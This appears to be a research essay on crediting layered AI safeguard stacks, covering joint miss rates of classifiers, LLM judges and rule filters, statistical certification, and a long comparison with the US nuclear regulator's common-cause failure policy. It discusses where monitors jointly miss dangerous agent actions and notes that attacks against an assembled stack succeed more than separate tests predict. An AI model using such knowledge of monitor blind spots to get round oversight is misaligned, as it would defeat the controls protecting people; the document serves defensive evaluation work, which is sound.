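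Confidence limits also guard against luck, but they require more testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a single miss rate is below 0.02 takes 149 trials without a miss. With two classes, the assessor can split the permitted 5% chance of error between them, which raises the requirement to 183 trials without a miss in each, or 366 in total. Ten classes need 263 each, or 2,630 in total. These are minimums, and a layer whose true miss rate is only just below 0.02 would probably fail such a test. Several broad classes may therefore earn a developer more credit than many narrow ones.

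New threats may fall outside both tested classes. If 5% of harmful requests do, an assessor with no evidence about them must assume that every one gets through. The credited risk is then 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.069, and most of it comes from the untested requests. The stack gets no credit against an attacker who can always find an untested class.

The text-matching rules show how large the error could be. They missed 6.2% of dangerous actions in a third collection, which their developers had used for tuning, and 6.1% in the broad one. In the specialised collection they missed 52.9%, where an assessor with only the other two results might have expected about 6%. The default rules did not target that area, and no attacker had adapted to them. Pooling the results hides this problem without solving it, because an overall miss rate also describes only the kinds of threat in the test.

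### The value of a backup

A layer with no marginal credit today may earn some later. Rule filter B, with a miss rate of 0.10, earns nothing while classifier A works, because A's miss rate is lower, at 0.05. If researchers find a reliable way around A and developers withdraw it, a developer that also has B still has a credited risk of 0.10. A developer that had only A has no credited protection left, so its credited risk is 1 and it must stop. Withdrawing A therefore raises B's marginal credit from zero to 0.90.

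A developer can account for the chance of losing A when it first decides whether to add B. Suppose its product earns 10 units a month, A has a one in ten chance of being withdrawn during the year, and replacing A would take three months. Without a backup, the product would have to stop for those three months, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 30 = 3 units a year. If B would keep the product running, it is worth adding at any annual cost below 3 units, even if it earns no credit while A works.

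This works only if the assessor accepts 0.10. If the pass mark is 0.05, A passes alone but B does not, so B is useful only if the assessor permits reduced service during the repair. Srivastava's R-BED framework allows this. When evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported returns to "Unresolved", and the framework does not permit full deployment if the claim concerns a severe or irreversible harm. Restricted operation can continue if another control, enforced outside the model and backed by evidence, prevents the harm from reaching people. A filter that misses one harmful request in ten might not meet that standard.

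Safety engineers have long used backups that do less than the main system. Littlewood and colleagues describe how British air traffic control in 2001 could revert to paper records after certain computer failures, and how some computerised aircraft controls could fall back on a series of simpler modes. An AI developer could similarly switch off an agent's riskier tools and let B screen what remains.

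B also has to withstand whatever disabled A. A copy of A on another server would help during an outage, but an attack that defeats A would also defeat the copy. Under R-BED, each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on, and a major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence that depends on it. If A and B share a base model and the flaw is in that model, the developer could lose credit for both. Even if they share no components, the requests that defeat A may be unusually hard for B, so the assessor should test B on them before relying on the old figure of 0.10.

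### Layers that still earn nothing

Crediting by class gives nothing to a layer if, in every class, some existing layer does at least as well, even if it is a different layer in each class. Giving no credit is often right. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* tested an extra pack of rules for cloud systems that caught 17 more actions in the specialised collection, but the study's four main judges had already caught all 17. Even with the pack, the rules missed 29 of the 87 actions there, while the DeepSeek judge missed 5, so the improvement earns no class credit in that collection.

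But D can fail the same test. If A misses 5% and D misses 10% in every class the assessor can define, D earns no credit, although it would still cut the true risk from 0.05 to 0.01. Within each class, D catches some of what A misses, but testing the layers separately can't show this. Even a very weak layer can help in this way. In the same study, a blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions and probably wasn't the best layer in any class, but it stopped two or three of the actions that each combination of three judges missed.

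## What happened when a nuclear regulator assumed that digital channels fail together

Nuclear power provides the closest observed case of an assessor refusing to credit layers that might fail together. In 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told companies proposing digital safety systems to assume that identical copies could all fail at once and to provide a different kind of backup. Some plant owners put off replacing old equipment, and industry representatives later blamed the policy for part of the delay.

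### Identical channels

A reactor protection system monitors quantities such as pressure and temperature. If they move out of range, it shuts the reactor down or starts emergency equipment. Engineers build the system from several redundant *channels*, each of which can detect the problem on its own. In a common design with four channels, any two can trigger a shutdown, so the system fails only when at least three channels fail. If each channel fails in one of every 1,000 emergencies, independently of the others, the system fails in about 4 of every billion.

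Now suppose that every failure comes from a flaw in software that all four channels run. The channels then fail together, once in 1,000 emergencies, and the extra channels are duplicate layers that add no protection. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several layers fail from one shared cause.

Regulators worried about failures with a shared cause before digital controls were common. According to the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), in 1969 the agency's predecessor asked reactor manufacturers to look for them. *Defense against common mode failures in protection system design* points out that in older hardware these failures often happened at different times, which helped plants cope. Identical software in identical systems, however, can fail everywhere at once.

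In their paper on instrumentation and control (I&C), *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, Thomas and Scarola (2018) explain how this happens. A software defect does nothing until a particular combination of inputs and internal states triggers it, and it survives testing only if testers missed that combination. Protection systems also spend most of their time on standby, when a channel that can no longer act looks just like one that has no reason to act. The defect can therefore stay hidden until an emergency.

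### The four points

The NRC's commissioners set policy after considering proposals from its staff. In a 1992 draft, which the National Academies later quoted, the staff described software design errors as "credible common-mode failures", using an older term for common-cause failures. The commissioners approved a revised position in July 1993, known as SRM-SECY-93-087. The NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* sets out its four points:

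1. The applicant must assess the diversity and defence in depth of the proposed system and show that it has dealt with vulnerabilities to common-mode failure.
2. For each event in the plant's accident analysis, the applicant must analyse what would happen if such a failure occurred too, and show that the design has enough diversity to cope.
3. If the failure could disable a safety function, the applicant must provide a diverse means of performing that function or a different one. It must also document why the same failure is unlikely to affect the backup.
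4. The control room must have displays and manual controls that are independent of the safety computers and different from them, so that operators can start critical safety functions themselves.

The commissioners relaxed the staff's proposal. They classed these failures as "beyond design-basis", which let applicants analyse them using realistic assumptions instead of the pessimistic ones applied to expected faults. They also dropped the requirement that the manual controls be safety-grade, and treated detailed specifications such as hardwiring as guidance to apply case by case.

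For duplicate layers, this policy had the same effect as the worst-case rule, because a fifth identical channel would earn no credit against a software flaw. But the NRC's policy gave diverse layers much more credit. Under point 3, a backup that failed more often than the main system, and so would earn no credit under the worst-case rule, could satisfy the whole requirement if the applicant documented why it was unlikely to share the flaw. The policy also set no limit on the probability of joint failure. It was a design requirement, which applicants met by showing that the plant could cope if the channels failed together.

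In slides for a 2022 public meeting, the NRC listed four ways to do this. An applicant could eliminate the failure through simple design or diversity within the system, limit its effects, mitigate it with other equipment or manual action, or show that the consequences were acceptable. Thomas and Scarola report that, for at least some events, most plants needed a separate *diverse actuation system*, a backup that starts safety equipment when the main digital system doesn't.

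Both ways of avoiding that expense were hard to use. An applicant could escape further analysis if a device was simple enough to test completely, which meant trying every combination of inputs and every sequence of internal states. A device with only 20 on-off inputs has more than a million input combinations, even ignoring their order. Thomas and Scarola describe one industry project that considered complete testing and found it impractical. The other way was to build "sufficient" diversity into the protection system. The NRC's guidance gave the example of two channels on one digital platform and two on another, but left other designs to case-by-case judgement. So before paying for the design work, an owner couldn't be sure how much diversity would be enough.

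### What plant owners did

Thomas and Scarola provide the most direct evidence that the policy affected investment. They write that common-cause failure in digital equipment "has been the reason some nuclear plant operators have deferred upgrades" of critical systems. Those operators kept their analogue equipment running through costly maintenance as suppliers and spare parts became scarcer. Digital safety projects had also cost much more and taken longer than expected, which had what the report calls a "chilling effect" on further investment.

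Thomas worked at Idaho National Laboratory and Scarola at a consulting firm. The US Department of Energy sponsored their report, which recommends that the department support further research. The laboratory was also planning plant modernisation with Exelon, a reactor operator, and two industry bodies. Thomas and Scarola were therefore well placed to hear why owners had held back, but they also had an interest in presenting the problem as serious. It is unclear how many operators they meant by "some".

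The mechanism they describe is plausible. Digital equipment saves money because one controller can do several jobs, controllers can share data, and a plant can use the same model throughout, but each of these also creates a shared point of failure. Plant designers prefer one type of pressure sensor, for example, because it reduces engineering work, training and the stock of spare parts. Requiring diverse equipment removes part of the saving that justified the upgrade. An AI developer similarly saves money by building several safeguards on one base model, and would lose some of that saving if an assessor required different models.

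In *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, Campbell (2022) put the industry's case to the NRC on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI). NEI's members include reactor operators, plant designers and engineering firms, which would benefit from cheaper approvals. Campbell argues that requiring diversity made systems more complex and added equipment, engineering and maintenance costs, and that accepting other methods would bring safer technology into use sooner.

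His figures on safety come from control systems, which run the plant from day to day and can cause emergencies when they fail. One utility reported that digital upgrades had cut the rate of emergency shutdowns linked to feedwater controls by 95% in one type of reactor, and the rate linked to turbine controls by 83% and 74% in two types. Protection systems respond to emergencies, so these figures are weak evidence of how much safety owners lost by keeping analogue protection systems.

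Campbell also argues that diversity does not protect against mistakes in the requirements. If engineers build the main system and its backup from the same faulty specification, both will work as designed and do the wrong thing. EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, likewise considers diversity of limited value against such errors. Similarly, two AI classifiers with different base models could both allow a dangerous use if their developers trained them on the same list of prohibited uses and the list omitted that use.

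NRC staff judged the policy more favourably. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) told the commissioners that the agency had used it successfully. The NRC's slides list reactor protection systems approved under the policy at the Oconee and Diablo Canyon plants and for the NuScale reactor design, along with other digital safety systems at Wolf Creek, Hope Creek and Browns Ferry. These approvals show that applicants could comply, but not how many owners decided not to apply. The NRC was also judging its own policy.

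The evidence indicates that the policy contributed to some postponed upgrades, but it is not enough to estimate how many. Measuring the effect would require a count of planned, completed and abandoned upgrades, with the owners' reasons, and neither side has provided one.

### Other reasons for delay

Thomas and Scarola treat qualification, which covers both technical and regulatory acceptance, as one of several obstacles. Owners also had to choose an overall design, make a business case, get through licensing and fit the work into short refuelling outages. Competition from cheap gas and subsidised renewables put them under pressure to cut costs. In *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades*, an article about new guidance in 2018, the NEI blames outdated regulation but also notes that the United States had built few reactors since the 1970s.

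According to the same article, the industry had installed digital upgrades in non-safety systems at most US plants over the previous 20 years. Duke Energy, for example, began a four-year project at its McGuire and Catawba plants in 2006. Owners were evidently willing to buy digital equipment when it didn't need approval as a safety system. But safety systems also had to meet many other requirements, including NRC guides on reviewing software, managing changes to it, documenting tests, testing individual units and specifying requirements. The comparison with safety systems therefore suggests that safety regulation as a whole discouraged upgrades, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the assumption of joint failure.

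The NRC's later changes don't show which of these explanations is right either. In May 2018 it clarified how owners could use qualitative assessments to show that a digital change would not make malfunctions more likely. The clarification covered safety equipment other than the main protection systems, and could let an owner make such a change without amending its licence. That September the staff reaffirmed the 1993 policy but accepted that some systems of low importance might need no analysis, and that existing equipment might make a new backup unnecessary. In January 2021, Revision 8 of BTP 7-19, the staff's review guidance, put this graded approach into practice.

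Meanwhile, the NRC had introduced a faster licensing process in December 2018. Owners could submit fewer documents, and the agency could approve a design before factory testing. According to the NRC's *10th WGDIC Meeting*, a progress report, the agency used this process in August 2021 to approve a digital upgrade of the core protection calculator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. The approval fits the view that licensing costs had held owners back. But it came only seven months after Revision 8, so we can't tell from its timing which change mattered more, or whether the owner would have gone ahead without either.

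### The revision of 2023

Industry had sought a larger change for years. In 2009 the NRC staff reaffirmed the policy after an industry paper proposed using risk information to avoid diverse actuation systems. Thomas and Scarola write that such efforts failed because risk models could not accurately estimate how likely a digital design defect was, and because an accident with the main safety system disabled would have serious consequences. They add that a backup might start safety equipment by mistake, but designers could make this very unlikely and the plant could manage the result.

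Dorman's August 2022 paper proposed keeping the existing route to approval and adding one based on risk. Applicants could use the new route to argue that a particular joint failure was not important enough to require a diverse backup. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, outside experts who advise the commissioners, called the approach reasonable in its *SECY-22-0076, "Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures"* (2022). It also stressed the importance of manual backups that don't depend on software.

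The commissioners approved the change, with edits, on 25 May 2023. Veil (2023) circulated the new text to NRC staff in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*. Under the revised point 3, the applicant must show that it can reasonably prevent or mitigate a joint failure, or that the failure is not significant to risk. A diverse backup is required only if the failure is significant and the applicant has not shown that other measures are adequate. The commissioners' edits, which appear in the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, also let applicants propose an alternative to the manual controls in point 4 if the plant would be just as safe.

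The main requirement of the 1993 policy had therefore lasted 30 years. Campbell argues that the original reasons for the policy had disappeared, because the staff had worried about a lack of experience and software standards, and both had since accumulated. An AI assessor who assumes joint failure because evidence is scarce could face the same complaint much sooner, since developers replace safeguards far more often than nuclear plants replace protection systems.

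### A failure probability of one

Under the new route, applicants had to assign a probability to joint failure, which brought the NRC closer to the worst-case rule. Dorman wrote that there was still too little experience to estimate that probability with confidence. The staff would therefore rely on *bounding assessments*, which use a deliberately pessimistic value. For the most important systems, they would not accept calculations that used better design techniques to justify a lower probability.

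The simplest pessimistic value is one. Suppose an event that requires the protection system occurs once in 100 years. If the digital channels all fail, other equipment and the operators prevent core damage in 999 cases out of 1,000. If the assessor sets the probability of joint failure to one, the annual risk from this event is

0.01 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. If the assessor accepts a probability of 0.01 instead, the result is one in 10 million.

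Setting the probability to one gives the digital system no credit, so the plant has to rely on its other defences. This can be stricter than the worst-case rule. If the digital system failed once in 10,000 emergencies and the other defences failed once in 1,000, the worst-case rule would credit the plant with the lower rate, one in 10,000. But setting the probability to one also gives more credit for a diverse backup. A backup that halved the other defences' failure rate, to one in 2,000, would halve the calculated risk, whereas the worst-case rule would give it no credit.

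The NRC and NEI disagreed about this value while the staff were preparing Revision 9 of the guidance, which was published in May 2024. According to the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, NEI objected that a value at or near one would exaggerate risk when combined with other cautious assumptions, such as those in fire models. It wanted applicants to be able to use justified best estimates. The NRC replied that the available data could not support such estimates, but that reviewers could accept cautious values below one if the applicant gave a technical justification.

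NEI and the NRC also disagreed about the other factor in the calculation, the 0.001. That figure must describe how often the remaining defences fail *given* that the digital system has failed, as in the exact formula for a stack of safeguards. A failure that blanks displays or disables controls could make the operators less reliable. NEI wanted the analysis to consider only the actions operators would take to compensate for the failure, but the NRC insisted on including every operator action the failure could affect. For an AI stack, the equivalent question is how well a human reviewer performs when the classifier that normally flags suspicious cases has missed one.

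### Old safeguards and new requirements

Owners postponed replacing ageing systems, whereas the incentive objection concerns developers who leave out an extra layer. The NRC's 2024 guidance treats licensed plants as already having adequate protection for their existing equipment, while new technology may require additional features. Thomas and Scarola note that analogue components did not face the diversity requirements that apply to their digital replacements. An owner could therefore avoid the cost of a diverse backup by keeping the old system.

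An AI assessor could create the same incentive. The developer in the earlier example faces 100 harmful attempts and loses 0.5 units for each one that succeeds, so it gains by paying 1 unit to cut the miss rate from 5% to 2%. Suppose it would do this by replacing its classifier, but the assessor requires any new classifier to have a diverse backup, which costs 3 units, and leaves existing classifiers alone. The new classifier and backup together would let through only 0.5% of attempts, but they would cost the developer 4 units and save it 2.25. The developer therefore keeps the old classifier, and the true risk stays at 5%.

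The worst-case rule would not discourage this replacement, because the new classifier would get credit without a backup. The nuclear case is therefore better evidence about the burden of attaching a requirement to new equipment than about the effect of denying credit to an added layer.

If the assessor required the backup with both the old and new classifiers, the developer could no longer avoid the backup's cost by keeping the old one. In this example, the developer would still keep the old classifier, because with the backup in place, the better classifier would reduce risk too little to justify its cost. But if the backup stopped three quarters of what either classifier missed, the true risk would fall to 0.0125, lower than the 0.02 from replacing the classifier without adding a backup.

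## Crediting layers whose diversity has been demonstrated

The NRC left applicants unsure how much diversity would be "sufficient". An assessor of AI safeguards could specify in advance how much is enough. The worst-case figure would remain the default, but a developer could replace it with a lower one by providing evidence about joint misses. This answers the incentive objection because developers could earn credit for adding a diverse layer, though still not for adding a duplicate.

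In the earlier example, layer D stops 40 of the 50 requests in 1,000 that get past A, B and C. Suppose the developer runs all four layers on 1,000 new harmful requests and 10 get past all four. The assessor can then be 95% confident that the joint miss probability is below 0.017. Adding D therefore cuts the credited risk from 0.05 to 0.017, while improving A would cut it only to 0.04.

### Testing the assembled stack

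If a stack's joint miss probability is *p*, the chance that it stops *n* harmful cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 299, that chance is just under 5%, which explains the earlier figures of 299 clean trials for a limit of 0.01 and 2,995 for 0.001. The number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the limit. The calculation holds however the layers depend on each other, but the cases must be a random sample of the requests the credit will cover.

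A good stack can easily fail a test that permits no misses. The assessor can make the test fairer by allowing a few misses and requiring more cases.

| Joint misses allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.01 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.001 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

The developer has to commit to one row before testing and report every attempt. A stack with a true rate of 0.01 has a 5% chance of passing the 299-case test in one try, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

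Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a test that remains valid however often the developer checks the results. Applied to safeguards, it works like a bet against the claim that the joint miss probability is at least 0.01. The developer starts with a notional stake of 1. Every harmful case that the stack stops multiplies the stake by 1.0091, and every joint miss cuts it to a tenth. If the claim is true, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The developer can stop and claim its credit as soon as the stake reaches 20, which takes 332 cases without a miss or 587 with one. In simulations of the general method, at most 4.7% of runs ended in a false certificate; the method permits up to 5%.

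When one layer is a human reviewer, a joint test can take less work than expected, because the reviewer only has to judge the cases that every automated layer missed. If classifier A misses 5% of harmful cases, a test with 2,995 of them sends the reviewer at most about 150. The developer should also mix in harmless cases, because a reviewer who knows that every case is harmful will block them all.

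Testing the layers separately and comparing the results is not an adequate substitute for testing them together if an attacker can respond to each layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six of their seven safeguards one at a time and counted the harmful goals for which every attack succeeded, which gave a predicted success rate of 47% against the six together. When they attacked the assembled stack, the rate was 57%. The best of the six alone let through 65%, so the correct credit for the other five was 0.07, less than half the 0.17 predicted from the separate tests. Those tests used the same goals for each safeguard, but the attacker wrote different prompts. Some of the layers also changed what the others received.

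An assessor who sees only a table of passes and failures can't tell whether the layers ran together. Bhardwaj and colleagues note this problem in their own certificates. Their software defaults to the weaker method, designed for separately collected results, unless the tester states that the whole system ran on every case. A safeguard assessor could also ask for the logs.

### Bounds from pairs of layers

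Sometimes nobody can test the whole stack. The layers may come from different suppliers, or a new reviewer team may not yet exist. Data on pairs can still help, because a case that gets past three layers has also got past every two of them. For three layers,

P(A, B and C all miss) ≤ min(P(A and B miss), P(A and C miss), P(B and C miss)).

Suppose tests show that the fraction of harmful requests missed by both layers is 0.015 for A and B, 0.020 for A and C, and 0.040 for B and C. The credited risk then falls from 0.05 to 0.015, the lowest of the three. The developer doesn't need to show independence to get this credit, since each pair here fails together more often than independent layers would.

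The general method is a *linear program*, which finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity subject to a list of constraints. Bhardwaj and colleagues use one to find the lowest probability that every agent in a system succeeds. A stack of safeguards needs the highest probability that every layer misses, and the steps are the same:

1. With three layers, each harmful case has one of eight outcomes, from "all stop it" to "all miss it". The probabilities of these outcomes are the unknowns.
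2. The probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to one.
3. They must match the measured miss rates of the single layers and of the pairs. To allow for sampling error, the assessor replaces each measured rate with a confidence interval and divides the permitted chance of error among the intervals.
4. The program finds the largest value that "all miss it" can take.

For three layers with low miss rates, the answer is the rate of the best pair, which is 0.015 in the example. With more layers, the constraints can interact and lower the answer further. The number of outcomes doubles with every layer, so the method works for a few layers but not for fifty.

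Data on pairs of layers has a limit that resembles the worst-case rule. Once A and B have a joint failure rate of 0.015, C gets no credit unless its joint failure rate with A or B is lower. C might stop most of what gets past both A and B, but only data on all three layers could show that.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the value of such extra data in a four-agent system on 717 tasks. All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. Using results for only single agents and pairs, the program could guarantee a success rate of at least 24.6% at 95% confidence. Adding results for groups of three raised the guarantee to 41.2%. Applying the standard exact method to the observed results for all four gives about 50%, so testing all four together is still better when possible.

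A developer might instead fit a statistical model of dependence to the pair data and report its prediction. Bhardwaj and colleagues show why this is unsafe. They constructed a case in which three components each succeed 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. All three could then succeed together between 33.0% and 46.5% of the time, and a common model predicts 39.2%. When the true rate was 33.0%, the model's lower limit, which should be correct 95% of the time, was correct in 36% of simulations with 250 observations. With 2,000 observations it was correct in only 1%, because more data increased confidence in the wrong estimate. The linear program's lower limit was correct in every simulation.

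### What a second layer earned in a real test

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, an October preprint by Chenglin Yang of the University of Lancashire, reports joint results for real safeguards. Yang collected 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which should be blocked. A rule layer and four language-model judges classified each action. Three of the judges were Claude models, and the fourth is recorded as GPT-5.5. The results here cover all three of Yang's collections, while the earlier figures for this study came from two collections and a fifth judge, from DeepSeek.

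Two of the Claude judges each missed 59 of the 560 actions (10.5%). If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 29 (5.2%). The rule layer alone missed more, 75 actions (13.4%), but it and one of those judges both missed only 7 (1.3%), slightly below the 1.4% that independence predicts.

The worst-case rule would give no credit to either second layer. The table shows the credit each would receive based on joint evidence, first using the measured rates and then using upper limits at 95% confidence calculated from the published counts.

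| Stack | Joint misses out of 560 | Credited risk, measured | Marginal credit | Credited risk, upper limit | Marginal credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 59 | 0.105 | – | 0.129 | – |
| Two judges | 29 | 0.052 | 0.05 | 0.070 | 0.06 |
| One judge and the rules | 7 | 0.013 | 0.09 | 0.023 | 0.11 |

Both layers earn slightly more credit at the upper limit because the single judge's figure also rises. A stricter check uses only the 59 actions the first judge missed. The second judge stopped 30 of them and the rules stopped 52, so at 95% confidence the second judge stops at least 40% of such actions and the rules stop at least 79%. Both layers therefore deserve some credit, and the rules deserve more despite their higher overall miss rate.

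These limits apply if the developer chose the pair before testing. The five layers form ten pairs, and a developer that waited to pick the pair with the best result would benefit from luck. Allowing for ten choices raises the credited risk of the judge and rules from 0.023 to 0.030.

None of these pairs would meet a pass mark of 0.01. Even the full stack of five, which missed 2 of 560 actions, has an upper limit of 0.011 on its miss rate. It would have passed with the same two misses in 628 actions.

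Yang also converts each joint miss rate into a number of equivalent independent layers:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*),

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. The two judges count as 1.32 layers, with a 95% interval of 1.16 to 1.49. The judge and the rules count as 2.06, with an interval of 1.72 to 2.48. Across all the pairs, two judges are worth between 1.21 and 1.57 layers, and the rules with one judge between 1.80 and 2.13.

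The count has a floor, which is its value when the misses are fully nested. The floor is 1 when two layers have equal miss rates and rises as the rates move apart. For the judge and the rules, the floor is 1.06, so a count of 2.06 is informative. The weak blocklist that missed 85.7% of dangerous actions has a count of 1.91 to 1.97 when paired with the judges, but the floor for those pairs is already 1.83 to 1.88. A reader who didn't know the floor might mistake the blocklist for an almost independent layer.

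The count is also a poor measure of how much harm gets through. Two independent layers that each miss half of all harmful cases have a count of exactly 2, but together they let through a quarter of those cases. An assessor should therefore base credit on the joint miss rate and use the count only to compare possible combinations.

Developers and assessors must also agree on what counts as a miss. The layers could refer an action to a human instead of blocking or allowing it, and the figures above count referrals as catches. The GPT-5.5 judge referred 47 of the 560 actions. Counting those referrals as misses raises its miss rate from 1.4% to 9.8% and its joint misses with the rules from 2 to 10. Yang found that this choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. A referral should earn credit only if a reviewer will be there to receive it, and that reviewer should preferably have been part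 of the test.

Yang tried to show that the rules and the judges fail independently, but could not. The planned test required an odds ratio, a measure of association that equals 1 under independence, to lie between one half and two. None of the four pairs passed, mainly because there were too few joint misses to measure the association precisely. But an assessor who credits joint misses directly doesn't need independence, since seven misses in 560 support a credited risk of 0.023 either way. R-BED requires proof of independence before it allows multiplication, which is a harder test than crediting a measured joint rate would require.

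The results have other limits. Yang developed the rule layer, and all three collections come from the same project. For one of them, a human relabelled 224 actions and Yang discarded the 31 on which the labels disagreed, so that collection lacks ambiguous cases. Nobody adapted attacks to the safeguards. In 50 of one judge's 112 batches, the provider used a different model version from the one Yang had requested, and usually only a log entry showed the change. A developer that doesn't keep such logs may not know which stack it has tested.

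### Copies, models and vendors

The two judges in the table are different models, so a second copy of the same judge would probably receive even less credit. In their August preprint, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this kind of substitution with AI agents. One agent handed its work to another in 18,000 simulated retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code checked whether each agent followed its instructions. The first agent always used Mistral Small, while the second used the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor, or a Google model, for 6,000 tasks each.

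| Second agent | Failure rate of the better agent | Rate at which both failed | Rate expected if independent | Both failed, as a share of tasks with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.146 | 90% |
| Different model, same vendor | 0.393 | 0.382 | 0.199 | 74% |
| Different vendor | 0.369 | 0.331 | 0.140 | 79% |

With two copies of one model, both agents failed on 2,177 of the 2,418 tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model significantly weakened the association between the agents' failures, in this arrangement and two others. Changing the vendor as well did not consistently weaken it further. The 74% looks better than the 79% only because the smaller model often failed when the first agent succeeded. Odds ratios, which are less affected by such differences in ability, show no significant difference between the two vendor conditions.

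The comparison between the second and third columns matters more to an assessor. If these agents had been layers in a stack, the worst-case rule would have credited the figure in the second column, and the true risk would have been the figure in the third. The two differ by about 0.01 in the first two rows and 0.04 in the last, so the worst-case rule would have been nearly right each time. Assuming independence would have understated joint failure by about half or more.

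The agents, however, were doing business tasks rather than acting as safeguards, and a mistake by the first could cause the second to fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues also found that agents sharing a model failed together more often when they worked separately, so the handoff doesn't explain the whole effect. But they cannot separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing its ability, and they ran all the tests on one day. Neither their paper nor Yang's has been peer reviewed.

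Yang's results for safeguards also suggest that using a different vendor adds little diversity. The DeepSeek judge, tested on 431 of the dangerous actions, shared its misses with the other judges about as strongly as the Claude judges did with each other. Pairing it with GPT-5.5 was worth 1.26 layers when referrals counted as misses, while pairing it with the rules was worth 1.83.

### Differences of mechanism

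Text-matching rules don't use a language model, which may explain why their misses differ from the judges'. Could an assessor credit this difference without a joint test?

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) considers a similar question for AI systems that write, protect and test software. Traditional standards treat a checker as independent if it has separate staff, management and funding. Two organisations can meet these criteria and still use the same AI model. Ghanem lists six things that two systems may share: training data, model ancestry, training methods and vendor, surrounding tools, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Choosing another vendor changes only some of these. Using fixed rules changes the method of checking, but both systems may still follow the same incomplete policy.

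Ghanem therefore proposes measuring independence for each pair of systems by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the product of the individual failure rates. The ratio is 1 if failures are independent and higher if the two systems tend to fail together. It is about 4.7 for Yang's two judges and about 0.9 for the judge and the rules. Ghanem also suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that systems built on the same models fail together when they write, protect and test software.

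A difference in mechanism can also help less on new material. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang ran the rules and three judges on 558 risky pieces of code from another research team. Every layer missed most of them. On a scale where 0 means fully nested misses and 1 means independence, the rules paired with a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, while pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. Pairing a judge with the rules still gave more diversity than pairing it with another judge, but the advantage was much smaller than in the earlier results. An assessor who relied on those results would have given the rules too much credit.

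Knowing the layers' mechanisms still helps a developer decide which pairs to test, and it gives an assessor reason to think a good joint result wasn't luck. An assessor could reasonably accept a smaller test for a new version of a rule layer if earlier versions' misses had shown low overlap with those of the same kind of judge. Without any joint data, though, a difference in mechanism only supports a prediction about joint misses.

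### Whether a harsh default produces evidence

Developers have to do this testing, and a defender of the worst-case rule can argue that its harshness encourages them to do it. The argument comes from contract law, where courts fill gaps in a contract with a default rule that often reflects what most parties would have wanted. Ayres and Gertner (1989), in *Filling gaps in incomplete contracts*, argued that courts should sometimes choose a *penalty default*, a rule the parties would not want, to give them a reason to reveal information.

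One of their examples is the English case of *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late and the mill lost profits while it stood idle. Under the rule from that case, a carrier pays only for losses it could have foreseen. A customer who expects unusually large losses therefore has a reason to say so in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. The worst-case rule could work similarly, because the developer usually knows more about its layers than the assessor does and can avoid a low credit by showing what it knows.

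Economic theory suggests that even a milder default might be enough. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom analysed a seller who can prove a product's quality or stay silent. Buyers who understand the seller's motives assume that a silent seller is hiding bad news, so the seller reveals everything.

Suppose five developers have safeguard stacks with joint miss probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and each knows its own figure and can prove it for free. If the assessor credits silent developers with the average, 0.03, the two best disclose their figures. The average of the other three is 0.04, so the developer at 0.03 discloses too. That raises the average to 0.045, so the developer at 0.04 also discloses. Only the developer at 0.05 stays silent, and the assessor can infer its figure.

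If testing is free, the average and the worst-case figure of 0.05 lead to the same result, but they differ once testing costs money. Suppose a test costs each developer as much as a 0.008 reduction in credited risk is worth to it. The developer at 0.04 would gain 0.005 by testing under the average rule, so it doesn't test, but it would gain 0.01 under the worst-case rule, so it does. The worst-case rule produces more evidence, although it also makes developers spend more on tests.

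The worst-case rule has another advantage when developers don't know their own figures beforehand. A developer might test privately and hide a bad result, which would earn it too much credit under the average rule. The worst-case rule would instead assign it a risk figure that its true risk cannot exceed, provided the individual miss rates are right.

The argument fails when a test costs more than the credit is worth. In the earlier model, the developer that loses 0.2 units per successful attack adds the layer only if the credit is worth more than 0.4. A joint test that costs another 0.5 raises that threshold to 0.9, or to 1.2 if the developer thinks the test has only a three in four chance of succeeding. If the credit is worth less than that, the developer neither tests nor adds the layer, and the original objection stands. Ayres later noted that, in his simple model with Gertner, the best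 rule could depend on subtle differences in the parties' costs of contracting. The best default for safeguards may likewise depend on testing costs that an assessor knows only roughly.

Those costs can be modest for automated layers. Yang's main set of verdicts from the three Claude judges, including 300 repeat checks, took 642 model calls, and the analysis ran on one laptop. Finding and labelling realistic harmful cases is likely to be the expensive part, especially in areas where few people have the expertise to write them.

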